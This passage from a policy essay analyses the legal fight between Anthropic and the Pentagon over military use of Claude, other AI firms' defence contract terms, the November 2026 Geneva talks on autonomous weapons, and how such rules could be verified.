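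The wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, partly because Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected the clause on lawful purposes. Each explanation fits part of what happened. The rejected clause could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it hardly explains the order to agencies with no military role or the ban on unrelated business, both of which Lin also had to judge.

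The courts also disagreed about whether a hearing would have made a difference. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. The D.C. Circuit majority found that hearing from the company first "would not have affected" the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority's prediction is plausible because Hegseth was publicly committed to the designation. But if an official's resolve is enough to make a hearing unnecessary, companies facing the most determined officials are the least likely to get a hearing, even though they need it most.

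Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including one by the full court. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 18 November the government asked the court to reject the request.

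### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI was a partial exception. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced its own agreement for classified work and said it had similar red lines against mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its contract permits use for all lawful purposes, and the published clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every attack, the clause may forbid very little.

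OpenAI relied more on controlling how its models were deployed. It said it would run them only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening the rules later would not loosen the contract. Amodei, who leads a rival company, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal message that the press later obtained. That criticism is too sweeping, because a model that runs only in the cloud can't guide a drone that has lost its link. It is fairer when applied to what the contract would prevent while the link is working.

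xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the standard of all lawful use for classified systems in February 2026, according to press reports. Google reportedly agreed to something similar that April. Its contract is said to express an intention to avoid mass domestic surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful operations. If so, the wording gives Google grounds for complaint but little power to stop anything.

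In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It left room for other military work. In February 2025 it removed both pledges. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Because the pledges were voluntary, Google could withdraw them without outside approval.

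### Who should decide

One reason to leave the decision to government is that, unlike a company, it answers to voters. Another is that armies need to know before an operation what their software will do. If suppliers set different policies, a unit's ability to carry out a lawful attack may depend on which supplier's model it uses.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, emphasises this uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Katsas reached a similar conclusion. He thought the president and the defence secretary must balance the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation against the risk that an unconstrained one might hallucinate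 targets.

This argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but it is a weaker defence of "all lawful uses" because little American law specifically limits autonomous weapons. The main rules are in a directive, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive or waive the senior approvals it requires. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore leaves the decision largely to the officials who want to use the weapon, while Congress has yet to settle it. Anyone who thinks elected representatives should decide has a good reason to support legislation such as the Senate's draft rules on autonomous weapons.

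The argument for Anthropic's side starts from the fact that a manufacturer knows its own product. An air force decides where its aircraft fly, but it should still listen when an engine maker warns that an engine may fail in ice. Such warnings matter even more for AI. According to Huamani (2026), government lawyers told the court in California that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would physical hardware. The lawyers used this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but a buyer who can't fully inspect a product also has more reason to take its maker's warnings seriously, especially when the maker loses money by giving them.

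However, a company can know how often its model fails without knowing how many failures are acceptable. That depends on the alternatives, which the military usually knows better. A refusal based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough. Anthropic's claim to be making a technical judgement would be stronger if it published what test results would change its mind.

A company can also refuse for moral reasons, just as a person may decline to make weapons no matter how well they work. Such a refusal requires no special expertise, and it takes no decision away from the government as long as it can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so calling Anthropic's position a veto over military operations is misleading. The description would be fairer if Anthropic had the only usable model, or if it had hidden the restrictions until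 a commander needed the forbidden function.

A reasonable arrangement would let a supplier state its limits before signing a contract, train its model to match them, and tell the buyer exactly what the model will refuse. The buyer could test those refusals and choose another supplier if it disliked them. The supplier would have no say over individual operations, and the government would not punish it for turning down the contract. This would meet most of the Pentagon's legitimate need for predictable software, but it would not stop a government from getting the weapon it wants.

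Suppliers can keep the government from buying AI for a particular use only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is about 41% (0.8⁴), so the government would probably find a seller. Penalties make refusals less likely. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it, if left fully in place, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and its competitors can read that figure in the court record. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon regardless of which supplier it used, and no company would lose business to a rival by complying.

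## Negotiating and verifying an international agreement

Congress can bind the Pentagon but not the Russian or Chinese armed forces, so governments need an international agreement to limit several armies at once. They have mainly sought one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating.

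### How one government can block a mandate

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. The expert group needs a mandate before it can negotiate a treaty. The mandate is a short text that sets the group's task and deadline, and members must adopt it by consensus too.

Each meeting starts by adopting an agenda and rules of procedure, so a government can object before anyone discusses weapons. In November 2023 Russia held up the rules for more than a day of a three-day meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. Members then worked informally, which kept observers out of the few sessions that dealt with substance. Russia alone also got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Objections on the last night can be the most effective, because the other delegations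 must then choose between a weak text and no text.

Human Rights Watch (2022) lists four weaknesses of the CCW: its reliance on consensus, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. But consensus also keeps the military powers in the talks, because other states cannot outvote them. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. This view suits Russia, which can veto decisions there, but South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them to another forum.

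A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let other states adopt one without joining it. A government that blocks a protocol anyway probably worries about its indirect effects, such as pressure on suppliers and allies.

### The November 2026 conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. The proposal named no specific prohibitions but would have built on the elements that the experts had agreed in September (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus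 Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The resolution put pressure on the CCW but could not override its consensus rule.

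On the first morning in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Six hours later, the conference president was still looking for a solution. Delegations eventually negotiated informally in private. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said procedural disputes had also prevented members from reviewing how well they were applying the existing convention, A News reports.

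A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. The United States instead proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
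- On Friday a "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By 3:30 a.m. the verb was "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

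Members adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will report in 2028 and may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

Russia and the United States both opposed a commitment to binding rules, but they seem to have behaved differently. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported that diplomats had told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. This difference affected the mood of the talks more than the result, because either government could have blocked a stronger text.

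A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 a General Assembly resolution that Russia itself sponsored set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that mandate called for a convention, whereas the current mandate on autonomous weapons leaves the kind of document open, so the result need not be legally binding. Earlier mandates were weaker still. In 2021 members agreed to elaborate "possible measures", as Reaching Critical Will reported at the time, and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by the Government of the Netherlands. The task has therefore grown in five years from possible measures to a whole instrument.

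Nakamitsu says the way to a binding treaty is "still open". That is formally true, but Russia and the United States can repeat their 2026 refusal in 2028. The two-year limit may be most useful to governments that want a treaty, because it gives them a date for deciding whether to pursue one elsewhere.

### What governments have said themselves

Press accounts disagree about the European states and China. In one passage, Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol, and in another that Britain, France and Germany opposed binding law. The governments' own statements at the September preparatory meeting, as the United Nations transcribed them, are a better guide:

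| Government | Next step it wanted | On binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion | No convincing case for new restrictions |
| United States | A multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical issues | No position stated |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus | Supported developing rules, without saying whether they should bind |
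| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | No position stated |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but ready to accept whatever gained consensus | No position stated |
| Germany | More work on a "meaningful instrument" | No position stated |
| India | Enough time to continue deliberating | Warned against parallel sets of rules |
| Japan, South Korea, Israel | Continued discussion in the CCW | No call for a binding treaty |
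| Norway, Switzerland | Negotiations | A binding instrument as the aim, possibly with non-binding parts |
| Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand | Negotiations | A binding instrument |

None of the three large European powers asked for a binding treaty, but France was open to negotiations and Britain did not mention them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a consistent account, relaying Politico's reporting from November that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and Britain resisted binding rules. Positions may have shifted between September and November, and diplomats' recollections are the main evidence of what happened in private.

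China's position is less clear. Antena 3 lists it among the states that expressed support for a protocol or openness to one, but it had abstained in New York three weeks earlier. A French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". An older position may explain part of this. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries calling for new law, but "on use only". Such a treaty would let China develop and stockpile the weapons while promising not to use some of them.

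### Four routes to an agreement

A CCW protocol would have the most weight if the military powers joined it. The best precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which members adopted before any army had used such weapons widely. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so a rangefinder that blinds someone by accident remains legal. Armies gave up little by accepting it, but they would give up more by restricting autonomous weapons, because drones that can finish an attack despite jamming are already useful in Ukraine. Since 1995, CCW members have tightened the rules on mines and added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but they have not banned another type of weapon.

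Members can get around part of the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members (65 of 128) can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. The group counts 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is only one more than needed, and some of them may not want to go ahead over Russia's objection. Article 8 also requires that states adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could argue that any one state can still block the protocol's adoption.

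The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote rather than consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia never signed and the United States never ratified, but China joined in 2020. A vote can therefore create a treaty that some major powers join later, but it can't force them to.

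Willing states can also negotiate outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997, about 14 months later. CCW members also failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then began a similar process in 2007, and states adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that a treaty on autonomous weapons could take 15 months, and these precedents support her estimate.

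The negotiations could move quickly partly because the governments most attached to the weapons stayed away. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities. The precedents only partly support that view. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and in 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced it would stop producing them, although the United States had not joined the ban. But Russia and Ukraine, which are both outside the cluster munitions treaty, have used these weapons against each other since 2022.

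Pressure on suppliers would probably be less effective against autonomous weapons than against cluster bombs. Cluster bombs have no civilian use, whereas the minicomputers in the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia are ordinary commercial products.

The landmine treaty has also begun to lose members. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it. All five border Russia, which never joined. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely, but that had changed by the time they left. This is a bad sign for the Red Cross's similarly worded proposal to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, because the same countries might want to be exempt from that ban too. However, the treaty required them to announce their withdrawal six months in advance, which gave parliaments, allies and critics time to respond.

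The fourth route is a declaration that creates no legal duties. In 2023 the United States launched one on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and dozens of countries endorsed it. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly and revise it as technology changes, and it may lead armies to adopt better tests. But a new government can drop it without notice.

These routes can be combined. A declaration could establish good practice while willing states negotiate a treaty that others join later. But a weak CCW instrument could let governments claim that the matter was settled. For this reason, about 50 states, most of them members of the cluster munitions treaty, blocked a weaker CCW protocol on those weapons in 2011. They were able to block it because the CCW decides by consensus, a requirement that can also protect a strong rule.

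### Checking a rule about software

Any of these agreements would be hard to verify because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight. Inspecting the drone before the update would reveal little about how it would operate afterward. Even if an inspection of the code were honest, inspectors would have to establish that the drone flew with the version they had examined.

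The missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia were good evidence that nobody was steering those drones, but finding a receiver in a wreck would not prove that anyone had used it. At a press briefing before the November conference, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used autonomous weapons, according to Swissinfo, despite detailed reports from Ukraine. An international body accusing a government of a breach would probably need stronger evidence than journalists do.

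Some rules need stricter checks than others. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on members' own reports. Such treaties can work if members have their own reasons to comply or if breaches are easy to see, as with a minefield. Verification matters more when a secret breach would bring a large military advantage.

### What each kind of check would reveal

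The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep records to prove that a person had ordered each attack. A control station would store what the operator saw, what she ordered and when. Software would then compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The army would keep the record and send only the hash to an international body. If an attack seemed suspicious, the body could ask for the record of that attack alone and check it against the hash.

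If an army sent the body a hash for every strike, the body and any spy inside it would learn how many attacks the army makes and when. The army could avoid this by sending one combined hash each day. Opening a record would reveal more, including the quality of the camera, the unit's procedures and perhaps its location. Waiting some months before opening it would make much of this information less useful to an enemy.

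Inspectors would need to open only a few records. For example, if they knew of 1,000 strikes and 5% had no human order, checking 60 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But they would have to compile the list of strikes themselves, from wreckage, witnesses and satellite images, because an army that supplied the list could leave out the autonomous strikes. Even a genuine record can't show that the operator thought about her decision, and an army could program a computer to press the button for her.

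A treaty could limit the number or types of weapons rather than their software. For example, it could cap the number of armed drones below a certain size, or ban those that can't receive an order to stop. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors might be able to count large uncrewed ships and aircraft in the same way. Small drones are too numerous to count reliably, because Russia and Ukraine each make them by the million every year, and a count that missed 1% would miss at least ten thousand. Countries that declared their weapons would also reveal to rivals the size of their stocks and the location of their factories, which are targets in wartime.

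Inspections after an incident would focus on the attacks that matter most. A neutral team could examine a wreck, read its software and determine whether the drone could choose its own target. This might reveal the drone's terrain images, its target classes and the weaknesses of its classifier, which would help an enemy fool it. The enemy usually has the wreck, so it may already have these secrets unless the software is encrypted. A treaty could require the owner to hand over the key, but one key might expose every drone with the same software. The team could limit the damage by publishing only its conclusions, if both sides trusted it.

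None of these checks would catch a government that obeyed the rules for years and loaded new software on the first day of a war. To make that harder, governments would have to build drones without the computing power to recognise targets, but they would then lose the protection against jamming that they wanted from autonomy.

### The arms-race argument

Opponents of new limits argue that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. By this reasoning, a country benefits from building autonomous weapons whatever its rival does, either to keep up or to gain an advantage. Both countries then build them, even if both would have preferred that neither did. In a joint appeal before the November conference, the UN and the Red Cross described a race towards greater autonomy as "already well underway", PBS reports. The Pentagon had set up its Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

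The usual reply is that agreements exist to solve exactly this problem. Suppose, with invented scores, that each country gains 3 points a year if both refrain and 2 if both build, while a country that builds alone gains 4 and its rival 1. In any single year, building pays. Now suppose they sign a treaty for N years, and that a cheat goes undetected for T years, after which both build. Cheating pays only if

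4T + 2(N − T) > 3N, which means T > N/2.

Over a ten-year period, a state would benefit from breaking the agreement only if the cheating went undetected for more than five years. Verification can be imperfect as long as it detects cheating soon enough that the state later loses more than it gained.

This reply fails if a brief advantage can decide a war, because a defeated country can't retaliate by building weapons afterwards. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, analyse a more extreme version of the problem, in which the United States wants to convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to drones. A promise that is easy to keep today may become hard to keep once breaking it would bring great power, and the people who made the promise may leave office. The most reliable assurance is what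 they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the threatened harm very difficult or impossible to carry out. The closest equivalent for drones is leaving out the target-recognition computer, but few armies at war would agree to that.

The arms-race argument is also weaker against some limits than others. An army that refuses to send drones after people in towns loses little in a battle against enemy tanks, and it must already spare civilians even if its enemy does not. Ukraine would probably lose more than most countries from a ban on autonomy, yet Antena 3 lists it among the states willing to consider a protocol. A cap on each side's autonomous drones, by contrast, makes sense only if the rival observes it too. Governments could therefore adopt rules to protect civilians without waiting for verification, and save the harder negotiations for limits that affect the military balance.

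### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one limit. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since 2022, American policy had been to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The Lima statement is narrower, because it covers the decision but not the early-warning software that might alert a president to incoming missiles. If that software gave a false warning, the president would still control the decision but could have only a few minutes to make it.

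The pledge was easier to make than a limit on drones, since neither president wanted a machine to take over his most important decision or expected to gain from letting one do so. It has no inspections, and Russia was not part of it. Antena 3 reports that two years later, during the Geneva conference, the United States said Xi and President Trump had talked that week about the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The United States still declined to commit to a binding treaty.
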